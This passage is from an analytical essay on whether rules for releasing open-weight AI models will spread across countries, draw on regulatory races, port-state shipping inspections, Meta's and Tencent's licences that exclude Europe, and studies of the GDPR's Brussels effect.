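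Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice, which is that much progress came from people who went ahead when most of their contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better, and that the curse can be real even if pressures towards conformity have more than offset it in the past. Neither side's examples settle much about AI models, because the answer depends on how harmful the particular release would be.

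For governments, the model's weaker assumption is probably that they share a goal. A government may permit a release because its own companies will gain, even if it accurately estimates the harm to others. Better evidence would correct an optimistic estimate, but it wouldn't change this government's decision.

### Whether one permissive country brings down the rest

The weakest-link problem can set off a race to the bottom, though it doesn't have to. Suppose a ban on releasing a certain kind of model costs a country 10 in lost business. The ban gives the country protection worth 30, but only if every other country that could release such a model bans its release too.

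| | All the others ban releases | At least one other permits them |
|---|---|---|
| This country bans releases | 30 − 10 = **20** | −10 |
| This country permits releases | 0 | **0** |

Each country does best by keeping its ban as long as the others keep theirs. In Scharpf's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country gains by undercutting the others even if they all stay strict. The incentive to keep the ban also fits Hirshleifer's more hopeful result that underprovision is less severe for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, since nobody on the island can neglect a dike and rely on the neighbours' dikes for protection.

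This arrangement is fragile, however, because once any country permits the release, a country that keeps its ban loses 10 and gets no protection. The remaining governments then have a reason to drop their bans. If one country could gain 25 by becoming the only supplier, it would permit releases even while all the others banned them. The figures exaggerate the collapse, because a country with a ban could still stop local companies from offering the model. But they show why strict governments should worry about the country that would gain most from being the only one to permit releases.

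### Which countries count

A lenient jurisdiction matters only if a developer there can build a leading model, or if one would move there to do so. Most governments can therefore be ignored. Tuvalu, for example, could permit every release without making any difference, because nobody there can train such a model.

The developers of the leading open-weight models in late 2026 are in China, the United States and the EU. If each of these three jurisdictions has the same 20% chance of allowing a release, the chance that at least one does is 49%, compared with 67% for five jurisdictions. If only two could build a particular model, the chance would be 36%, and a ban by one of them would cut it to 20%. Each jurisdiction's rules therefore have more effect when fewer jurisdictions can build the model.

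Computing power is one reason the list is short. Abiri cites estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Yet Chinese developers lead in open weights, so a country can matter a great deal with a tenth of the leader's computing capacity.

Over time, more organisations become able to train a model of any given ability. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell about tenfold between 2020 and 2022. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years, which a university or a small company could afford. Strict rules in the few countries that train the most capable models could therefore delay a dangerous release by some years without preventing it for good.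 The delay may still be worthwhile if hospitals and software companies use the time to repair their defences.

Leaks can also make a country's rules matter even if it couldn't have trained the model, because copies can be hosted there. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had intended for approved researchers, leaked onto the internet, and people made many altered versions.

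### Whether developers would move

A company can move its incorporation from Ohio to Delaware by filing papers, without moving its factory, because American courts apply the corporate law of the state of incorporation. AI developers have no equivalent right to choose their regulator. A government can apply its release rules to anyone who trains a model on its soil, or to any company with staff there, wherever the company is incorporated. To escape those rules, a developer would have to move researchers and find computing power elsewhere. The weights are the easiest part to move, but the home country's export controls may forbid sending them abroad.

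Companies nonetheless warn that regulation will drive them out. According to Abiri, OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development into countries with minimal oversight. Anthropic told the US government that American developers might have to move overseas. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

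This evidence is weaker than it appears. Anthropic's warning was about electricity shortages, not safety rules. The British survey recorded what founders were considering, not what they did, and Tech Nation linked its warning of an exodus to scarce capital and talent. Founders who move to California for investment would presumably do so under any AI law.

Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation can attract business. After Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under its supervision, those firms raised about 15% more funding. Countries with a reputation for leniency may also be stricter than their rivals suppose. In China, for example, Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while officials completed a security assessment. Abiri acknowledges that rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's response to the 2008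 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

These examples are evidence against the claim that any regulation makes firms leave, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of an outright ban on publishing weights. Supervised testing helped financial firms bring a product to market, whereas a ban would stop an open-weight developer from offering its product at all. A developer whose whole business depends on open weights would therefore have a stronger reason to move than a bank faced with more paperwork. Baidu's delay also does not show that China is strict about downloads, because it concerned a service for the Chinese public.

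Abiri's argument about the value of leading may be more directly relevant to a race to the bottom. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If a lead lasts only months, a government that gives up safety rules to gain one gets little in return. Abiri calls the result mutually assured deregulation, since every country ends up exposed to the risks that all of them have stopped controlling. Published weights shorten the lead further, because rivals can study and adapt them at once. But this argument wouldn't be very persuasive to a government that releases models to win users abroad rather than to stay ahead.

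### Flags of convenience and port inspections

Shipowners, unlike AI developers, can choose their regulator. A merchant ship comes under the law of the country that registers it, its flag state, and some countries accept ships from owners anywhere. Panama and Liberia built up large registers this way, and owners used these "flags of convenience" to save on taxes and crews. Norway lost so many ships to this regulatory arbitrage that it changed its own rules, opening a second register in 1987 to compete with the open registers.

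In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and caused the largest oil spill up to that time. European governments had control over their own ports even though they couldn't run Liberia's ship register. In 1982 fourteen of them agreed on the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, under which inspectors board foreign ships in port and check them against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. They can hold a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ban the worst offenders from the region's ports.

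The agreement now has 27 active members, including Canada. Their inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 9,879 of them, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships 688 times (4.18% of inspections) and issued 19 bans. The organisation also places flags on white, grey or black lists based on their record over three years.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
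|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three big open registers are all on the white list, although Panama only just qualifies. A bad flag now puts a ship's owner at a disadvantage, because inspectors choose ships partly by risk and a ship can't count as low-risk unless its flag is on the white list. A register seeking customers with business in Europe therefore has a reason to keep its standards up, much as Winter thought Delaware had a reason to protect shareholders.

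The lists don't prove that port inspections caused the improvement, because insurers and international bodies also put pressure on shipowners, and there is no comparison with a Europe that never inspected. The problem also persists. The detention rate was about 3% just before the pandemic, and in the neighbouring Black Sea scheme it reached 6.78% in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. A rising rate could mean worse ships or better-chosen inspections. Still, the case shows that lenient flag states don't have to set the standard in practice, as long as other governments can enforce their own at a later point.

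Ports provided an unusually good place to enforce shipping rules. A ship delivering oil to Rotterdam can't avoid the port, and while inspectors hold it there, it can't deliver oil anywhere else and its owner loses money every day. The ship will probably return, so inspectors can check it again and judge it by its record. They also didn't have to invent a standard, because most flag states had already signed the conventions that inspectors enforce.

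Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a user in Rotterdam can copy them even if the developer has no presence in Europe, and blocking that copy doesn't stop the others. The developer earns nothing from the download, so it loses no revenue if the download is blocked. It may never have another reason to deal with European officials. Governments also have no agreed international standard for deciding which weights are safe to publish.

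The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and so escape its port inspections. Someone who downloads a model for private use is similarly hard for regulators to reach. A company that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on servers in Frankfurt for paying customers is easier to reach, like a ship in port.

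## The view that rules split by territory, and the licences that exclude Europe

Even if governments can't stop private downloads, the rules that companies follow could still differ by territory. The clearest evidence for this third prediction is licences that let people use a model almost anywhere except Europe.

### A game between governments and firms

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes regulation as a game with three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology. It usually starts with activity on its own territory, where it has police, officials and information. Firms then decide whether to comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad (regulatory arbitrage). Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to what firms do abroad.

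Carmakers have difficulty evading a country's rules because customs officers can stop cars at the border. Evasion is easier for drug smugglers, whose goods are small and valuable, and easier still for many digital services. Gambling sites, for example, serve customers in countries that ban such sites.

Google Books shows how a firm can divide one product between two legal systems. Google scanned library books in the United States to make their text searchable, and successfully argued there that the scanning was fair use under copyright law. Europeans could use the finished service, but Google avoided European liability for the scanning because EU copyright law covers only copying done in the EU. Lancieri and colleagues compare the scanning to training an AI model, and showing snippets of the books to deploying it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for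 complying with EU copyright law, but whether that law covers training outside the EU is an open question. Developers therefore have some reason to train their models there.

Governments have sometimes closed such gaps. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which makes American companies hand over data wherever they keep it. American and European competition authorities also prosecute cartels formed abroad if they raise prices at home. The EU's AI Act covered foreign providers from the start, rather than after firms had evaded a local rule.

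The game gets more complicated once governments react to each other. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. A government can also write rules that favour its own industry over imports. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes.

| End state | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Firms can adapt their products cheaply, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
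| Harmonisation | Separate rules are expensive, and governments are close enough to agree | Cooperation on competition law |
| One regime spreads (the Brussels effect) | Firms gain a lot from selling one version, and other governments don't object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

In the first of these states, differences between countries do little harm. For instance, companies sell much the same goods in Europe and America with different warranties. In the last state, differences can become so large that firms leave, as Google and Meta left China. Apple could follow the European rule on charging sockets everywhere because no other government had strong views on which socket its phones used.

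### Why AI rules might fragment

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to end up mostly fragmented, because governments consider leadership in AI too important to accept another government's rules. The United States has worked with the EU to restrict China's access to advanced chips. China reserves some data about its citizens for companies that share the government's outlook. All three compete to subsidise chip factories. A government that treats AI as a matter of national security may accept worse models in return for more control over them.

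Users would also lose less if AI were split by territory than if social media were. Someone on a purely European social network can't reach friends in Brazil, but someone using a European chatbot loses nothing if Brazilians use another. The split would mainly hurt developers, who need a great deal of data and computing power and would have fewer customers to pay for it. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect occasional bursts of cooperation, perhaps between the United States and Europe to China's disadvantage. They think broad harmonisation would require something like a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

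Their argument is strongest for chips, data and hosted services, because a government can withhold all of these. It is weaker for published weights. A European company can download a model that a Chinese developer trained at great expense, and so benefit from the scale of the Chinese industry without any agreement between their governments.

The market for open weights hasn't divided into the blocs that Lancieri and colleagues thought possible. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that, without new models from the American companies Meta and Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one in mid-October 2026. Meta had just published its weights, while Reflection had so far only announced its model. Even Meta's model was behind the best Chinese ones, so a Western company that wanted the strongest model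 it could download still had to choose a Chinese one. Rivalry between governments had not prevented this, though they may yet forbid it.

### Two milder forecasts

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler predicted a partial split while the EU was still debating the Act. Engler expected a "limited Brussels effect" that would depend on how closely an AI system was tied to an international network. LinkedIn, for instance, recommends job candidates using data from its whole network, so it can't easily run one system for Europe and another for everyone else. A company that builds a separate hiring model for each employer can follow the European rules only where it has to. Engler thought many such companies would skip the expensive requirements elsewhere, such as human oversight, because software is easier to vary than a production line.

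Engler expected a clear Brussels effect for products such as medical devices, but even there the EU would not set the rules alone. The AI Act leaves the technical details to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones. Foreign companies and governments can therefore influence a European standard before it takes effect.

Engler disagreed with Siegmann and Anderljung about the notice that tells people they are talking to a chatbot. They thought companies could easily confine it to Europe. Engler predicted in a Brookings article that most websites would show it to everyone, because adding it is trivial, but that phone apps that already differ by country might not. The theory doesn't settle the matter, because making a separate version for Europe and showing the notice to everyone both cost almost nothing. Small differences in convenience could decide it.

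Open weights resemble both of Engler's cases. Each copy runs separately, like the hiring models, and its user can adapt it to local law. But all the copies come from one file, and the developer doesn't know which will end up in Europe.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also doubted that the AI Act would set a world standard. A company can switch AI models without losing contact with other users, which it would lose by leaving a social network. Crum therefore expects a fragmented market in which suppliers tailor applications to particular customers and countries. AI applications would then be easy to divide, whereas Bradford's argument depends on products being hard to divide.

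Crum also thinks other countries would find the Act hard to copy. Much of it requires companies to assess and document their own risks, and it leaves many standards to be set later. It also combines two different systems. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, such as hiring, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Either system could come to dominate, so a government that copied the whole Act would be adopting a design that is incomplete and still being tested.

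Crum writes that governments may instead practise "experimentalist governance", a term from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. Several governments face a common problem and don't know the best solution, so each tries its own rules, watches the results elsewhere and borrows what works. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different because their circumstances differ.

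Crum's forecast is more optimistic than that of Lancieri and colleagues, who expect rules to differ because governments are rivals. If governments are learning from each other, a test for dangerous abilities that works well in one country could spread to others without anyone having to impose it. Rivals might reject the same test because of where it came from. Crum's evidence for shared aims includes a statement on AI from a summit in Paris in February 2025, which China and every EU country supported. But the United States and Britain refused to sign it, which suggests that rivalry can prevent agreement even on general principles.

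The divisibility argument is also less convincing for models than for applications. A carmaker can fit a different voice assistant in each country and still build all of them on the same downloaded weights. If the danger lies in the weights, separate applications don't show that countries can choose different levels of protection.

### Meta's exclusion of European developers

A developer can treat Europeans differently by changing the licence, without making a second version of its model. Meta did this with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. The smaller models handled only text and were available in the EU. The larger, multimodal models also accepted images, and Meta's use policy withheld the licence's rights to them from any individual domiciled in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there.

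Meta also blocked downloads. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded a notice on the Hugging Face pages when the models came out, which said that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeated the licence clause. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published accept images, so the clause covered all of the new weights.

The clause does not apply to "end users of a product or service" that contains a multimodal model. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an engineer in Munich who works for an American company may build a product with Llama 4, because the employer's licence covers the work, but an engineer in Munich who works for a German company may not. The American company can sell its product in Germany, and the second engineer can use it there. Neither engineer may run the model at home for a private project.

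An American subsidiary of the German company could also use the model, as long as nobody at the parent company helped develop or distribute the product. The clause therefore restricts European developers much more than European consumers, and it gives an American company an advantage over its German rival in the German market.

Meta had announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models from the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A month earlier, after the Irish privacy regulator intervened, it had paused plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, so privacy law was probably the more immediate concern. Lancieri and colleagues also treat the decision to withhold the models, and a similar one by Apple, as a way to pressure the EU.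 Both motives can be present, since a company that fears a law may also want voters and politicians to notice what they lose because of it.

### Tencent's wider exclusion

The Chinese company Tencent went further with its image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0. It released the model in September 2025 under a licence that states in capital letters that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). The licence has no exception for foreign companies that want to sell a product in those territories.

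Tencent's licence also forbids people to use or display the model's output in the places it excludes. A designer in Toronto may use the model to make a poster but may not show the poster in Paris. Tencent seems unlikely to pursue the designer, though, because under the licence it claims no rights in the output and all disputes go to courts in Hong Kong.

Tencent's licence gives no reason for excluding the EU, Britain and South Korea. The choice doesn't closely match laws on AI, because Britain had no general AI law like those in the EU and South Korea. All three have strict privacy laws, which may be a better explanation. If so, rules about AI releases were not the main reason either company excluded territories, and both exclusions are weaker evidence that such rules will divide the market.

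### Who has to comply after an exclusion

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models gave exclusions a more definite legal effect. The guidelines explain who counts as a model's provider and so must meet the AI Act's duties for it, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data.

Suppose a Canadian company builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model and sells the product in Spain. The Chinese developer normally counts as the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with anyone in Spain, because its model has reached the EU market inside the product. This changes if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products meant for the EU market. The Canadian company then becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

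So the duties pass from the company that trained the model to one that may know little about its training. The Canadian company would have to summarise training data it has never seen, using whatever the developer chose to publish. It would also breach a licence like Tencent's by selling the product in Spain, so a careful company would choose another model.

Tencent's licence looks like the kind of exclusion the Commission had in mind. Meta's clause fits less well, because it allows companies outside the EU to sell products containing its multimodal models to Europeans, and so does not exclude the models from products meant for the EU market. On a plain reading of the guidelines, Meta could still be the provider when an American company sells such a product in Germany. Meta wrote the clause before the guidelines existed, so it may not have been trying to meet this test. The guidelines are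 only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

### What an exclusion keeps out

Despite its exclusion of Europe, Meta expressly allowed American companies to bring its models there as part of a product, and allowed their staff in Europe to work with the weights. It is unclear how many companies did so.

The block on Meta's own download pages also didn't cover every copy. The licence allows people outside the EU to redistribute the weights, and the FAQ explains what notice to include when offering Llama 3.2 models in an online library. Unsloth, an American company that makes software for retraining models, put copies of the Llama 3.2 vision models on its Hugging Face pages. These would have worked just as well for a European who downloaded them, although that person would have had no licence to use them.

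Meta would have had trouble finding out. According to its FAQ, it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces.

Developers may not want to enforce their licences against everyone. Lambert writes that almost no one obeys the common requirement to display a model's name on products built with it. Lambert also expects many users to ignore the licence of Meta's newest open model, and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. A territorial clause may get more respect than the naming requirement, but only from companies with something to lose, especially those that would take on duties under the AI Act by ignoring it.

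The exclusions work because a developer can limit the rights to a model by territory, even though it can't limit where the file goes. This changes the calculation behind the Brussels effect, because an open-weight developer can publish the lax version everywhere and exclude Europe in the licence instead of paying for a second version. It may lose European business customers, but it also avoids the duties of a provider if the exclusion is clear enough. Europeans who ignore the exclusion can still use the model.

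In practice, the split applies mainly to European companies that obey licences, and they bear most of the burden. It might still satisfy a European regulator worried about biased hiring software, because the companies that sell such software are the most likely to stay away from a model whose licence excludes Europe, but it would do almost nothing for a regulator worried about someone using the model to plan an attack.

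### Newer models without the exclusions

Both companies have since published models on terms that include Europeans. In April 2026, Tencent released a preview of Hy3, a language model with 295 billion weights, with territorial restrictions. Tencent (2026) then offered the full version to developers worldwide under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without those restrictions.

VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* described the earlier restrictions as a hindrance to the model's adoption. In *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, ilintar, a Hugging Face user in the EU, thanked Tencent for listening to feedback. This suggests that some Europeans took the exclusion seriously, though one user's thanks doesn't prove that it had kept many people away. In August, Tencent was also working with the e-commerce company Cafe24 to offer Hy3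 in South Korea, another territory that the licence for Tencent's image model excludes.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small multimodal model, under the same Apache licence in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its much larger successor, which also accepts images, followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a custom licence with limited commercial terms and mentions no exclusion of Europe. None of the main restrictions Lambert lists is territorial; they include a separate agreement for companies earning more than $20 million a month. Nebius, a Dutch company, is among those offering the model to customers.

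The older models have kept their terms. Meta's FAQ still listed the EU restriction for multimodal Llama models in August 2026, and Tencent's new licence for Hy3 doesn't extend to Hunyuan Image 3.0. A European company therefore has to check each model's licence, even among models from the same developer.

These two companies' exclusions are the best evidence that open-weight releases will split by territory, but two companies are too few to establish a trend. Neither repeated its exclusion in its main open release of late 2026, perhaps partly because of competition for users. A developer that gives its model away to attract users gains little by excluding a large market.

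The AI Act may also have made a fully open licence more attractive. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. A developer that uses Apache 2.0 can therefore reduce its duties and keep its European users. This might help explain the licences for Hy3 and Muse Glimmer, but it fits Muse Spark Open less well because that model has commercial restrictions.

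The return to Europe isn't good evidence that the strictest market sets the rule, either. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and tested the model against the company's own framework. It also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But Meta has accepted some European duties. The AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, a closed model that the company placed on the EU market in April 2026.

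Meta now withholds weights according to how capable the model is. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in October that the company would generally not open its most powerful models, "because of both safety and capabilities". Neither Americans nor Europeans can download the weights of Muse Wonder, the more advanced model that Meta launched that week.

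## What privacy law shows about firms facing a strict market

Bradford considered the Brussels effect particularly strong in data privacy, because internet companies would find it hard and expensive to keep one set of data practices for Europeans and another for everyone else. Researchers could test this by comparing what companies did before and after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, both for users the law protects and for users it doesn't.

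### What the GDPR demands and whom it covers

A company covered by the GDPR needs a legal justification to collect, use or share personal data. The user's consent is one, but it counts only if the company has clearly described each intended use, and the user can withdraw it at any time. Another is the company's legitimate interest, though regulators and courts can reject that justification. Users can also ask to see their data, correct it, have it deleted once the company no longer needs it, or take a copy to a competing service. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

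EU privacy law covers companies operating from the EU, even when their users live elsewhere. It also covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American website's dealings with Americans generally fall outside it.

If the company behind such a website gives Americans the European rights anyway, it may do so because two systems would cost more than one, as the theory behind the Brussels effect predicts. But it may also want to please its customers or keep American regulators quiet. A good test should therefore establish why companies extended the rights, as well as how many did.

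### What websites promised

Outsiders can rarely see what a company does with personal data, but they can read its privacy policy, and a company that breaks its policy risks legal action in both Europe and the United States. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States, excluding any run from the EU. The other 336 served users in Germany or in Britain, which was still in the EU at the time.

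Companies responded differently to the GDPR. Google and Facebook rewrote their policies for users everywhere. Amazon changed its European policies three days before the law took effect but did not change its American policy. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, published a new policy in Germany but kept its 2016 policy in the United States. Pinterest updated its policy for Americans too, but reserved rights such as deletion for Europeans.

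Frankenreiter first used software to measure how much of each policy was new. In the two weeks around 25 May, the American policies gained almost 20% new text on average. But between April and July, 37% of them gained no new text. Only 18% changed as much as Google's and Facebook's, which were more than three-quarters new, compared with 44% of the European policies.

The sample also included 67 services with separate American and European policies. On average, the share of new text was 13.7 percentage points higher in a service's European policy than in its American one. Since the same company wrote both, the gap can't come from differences between American and European companies.

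Software that counts new words would miss what Pinterest did, so the study also had people read the policies of 150 American and 96 European sites. They checked each policy against nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users they can have their data deleted, and noted whether it met each one for everyone, only for Europeans, or not at all.

| Policies in October 2018 | Sites meeting most of the nine requirements |
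|---|---|
| European sites | 73 of 96 (76%) |
| American sites, for EU users | 52 of 150 (34.7%) |
| American sites, for US users | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |

The 6.7% figure understates the Brussels effect, because most of the 150 American sites did not meet most of the requirements even for EU users, and a company that ignores a rule in the strict market is unlikely to follow it elsewhere. The 52 American sites that met most of the requirements for EU users are a fairer base. Ten of them, or about one in five, did the same for Americans.

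Frankenreiter then looked for signs that cost explained these decisions, using 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. If treating Europeans separately were expensive, sites with many European visitors should have been the most likely to give everyone the same rights. Large sites should have been the least likely, because they could spread the cost of a second system over more users. But the share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike.

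A dating or adult site was predicted to have about an 81% chance of adopting the same stronger policy for everyone, compared with 23.5% for an online shop with similar traffic. Such sites probably don't find it harder than other sites do to tell Europeans from Americans, but their users have obvious reasons to care about privacy. The sample of seventy sites is small, but the pattern suggests that companies extended the rights more to attract customers than to avoid running two systems.

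### Google, Facebook and a more favourable study

In ProMarket, Frankenreiter called the worldwide policies of Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm". Companies with their resources are unlikely to struggle with a technical task that much smaller websites managed. Facebook also announced its policy during the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook users' data, when it had strong reason to reassure the public and American regulators.

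In practice, Facebook treated European and American users differently. It said it would use face recognition only for people who turned the feature on. Europeans had to turn it on, but it was on by default for many Americans. This was among the allegations that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

Four of the five largest online services chose worldwide compliance, but these percentages give each of them the same weight as the least visited site in the sample. The GDPR therefore influenced the treatment of a larger share of people than the percentages suggest. That influence may also be less secure, because a company that extends rights by choice can withdraw them. Airbnb let users everywhere request deletion in April 2018, but by January 2019 its policy offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

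Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found more support for the Brussels effect. In their sample, 75% of firms used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. The pattern fitted the explanation Frankenreiter doubted, that firms want to avoid the cost of following two standards. It did not fit the idea that firms feared European fines if an American policy applied to a European.

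These figures make the two studies look more opposed than they are. Firms can use identical documents and still give people different rights, as Pinterest did. According to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with Davis and Marotta-Wurgler about their 177 firms, many American policies still fell short of the GDPR. But the studies reach different conclusions about how much cost matters, and neither settles the question.

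Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also found that an office in the EU was the strongest predictor of whether a firm gave Americans European protections. They suggest that lawyers in the European office persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. If so, a Chinese or American developer that publishes weights without staff in Europe would lack one of the main channels through which such rules spread.

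### What websites did

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (*Marketing Science*, 2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues measured websites' behaviour rather than their promises. A web page usually contacts other companies' servers when someone opens it, for example to fetch an advertisement or count the visit. These contacts can pass on information about the visitor, especially if the other company stores a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same device later. The average site in the study contacted about 16 outside domains.

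Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, to November 2018, six months after. They grouped the sites by location and intended audience, using clues such as the owner's address, the site's language and where its traffic came from. The table shows the immediate change in the number of outside domains each group contacted.

| Site based in | Audience | GDPR applies? | All outside domains | Domains that set cookies |
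|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Peukert and colleagues regard the last row as evidence of a Brussels effect because the GDPR did not apply to those sites. But the sites had few or no European visitors, so they were not saving the cost of a second version for Europe. Some may have expected their own governments to copy the GDPR, or wanted to be ready to enter Europe later. Others may not have known whether the GDPR covered them, since its scope was unclear in 2018.

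The sites based outside the EU with European audiences are closer to the firm in the theory, because they had to comply with the GDPR for some visitors but not others. The main data came from software that opened every page from California, so the 4.5% fall for these sites is what a visitor there would have experienced, even though the GDPR didn't protect that visitor. Data from users' own browsers, in America and Europe, also showed a fall.

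These changes were small, and some didn't last. The number of outside domains that sites contacted soon started rising again, and by November 2018 sites with no link to the EU contacted more than they had before the GDPR. Cookies stayed below their earlier level on sites the GDPR covered, but had returned to that level on other sites by October. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, a study in *Management Science*, found a similar rebound. Websites' use of outside technology companies fell by 15% for EU residents in the week after the law took effect. The overall change had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

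Peukert and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the GDPR caused the fall, because they had no group of websites that it couldn't have influenced. But one of their checks supports that explanation, since online piracy sites, which could be expected to ignore the GDPR, showed no significant change.

The GDPR also increased Google's market share as the market shrank, a side effect that lawmakers probably didn't want. Google's services lost some business, but many rivals lost more. Its share of outside contacts rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%, across all its services, and by 1.4 points, from 39.4%, in software that analyses a site's visitors. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for a supplier's violations, so a large supplier with many lawyers may have seemed safer. Google could also ask users once for consent covering many of its products, which a small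 rival could not do.

### Rights on paper and code on the page

Both sets of findings can be right, because companies can vary some parts of a service by region more easily than others. A company can limit data deletion to Europeans by adding a sentence to its policy and checking where each request comes from. But an advertising tool is part of the page's code, so removing it only for Europeans means maintaining two versions of the page. Some companies therefore removed it for everyone.

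Frankenreiter accepts that a study of privacy policies would miss technical changes of this kind, and that such changes are harder to confine to one group of users. But they don't always spread, either. Frankenreiter cites another study, which found that many websites used cookies differently for Europeans and other visitors.

Frankenreiter also concentrated on the most visited American websites, whereas most of the fall that Peukert and colleagues found came from less popular sites. A small site may have deleted a tool it didn't need, while a large one could pay engineers to keep the tool for visitors outside Europe.

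Model weights are more like a web page's code than its privacy policy. They are even harder to vary by region than the code, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same file. The licence is more like the privacy policy, since its terms can differ by region. Meta and Tencent used licences to treat Europeans differently without changing the weights, much as Pinterest did with the right to deletion in its privacy policy.

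The privacy record therefore supports part of the case for a Brussels effect on open weights. If a developer changes the weights for Europe, the change will probably reach everyone, whereas the developer can easily limit written rights and duties to Europe. But the record gives little reason to expect large changes. Even in shared code, the number of third-party domains fell by only a few percent where the law didn't apply, and it soon recovered. If a developer removes something from the weights as a safeguard, it can't restore it in copies people have already downloaded, but it can leave the safeguard out of its next model.

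### The laws that other governments passed

The GDPR had more lasting influence on other governments' laws. Greenleaf, in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted 172 by March 2025. An average of 5.4 countries a year have joined since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives a lower total. Many of the laws counted are older than the GDPR or only partly similar to it, so neither total shows how many countries copied it.

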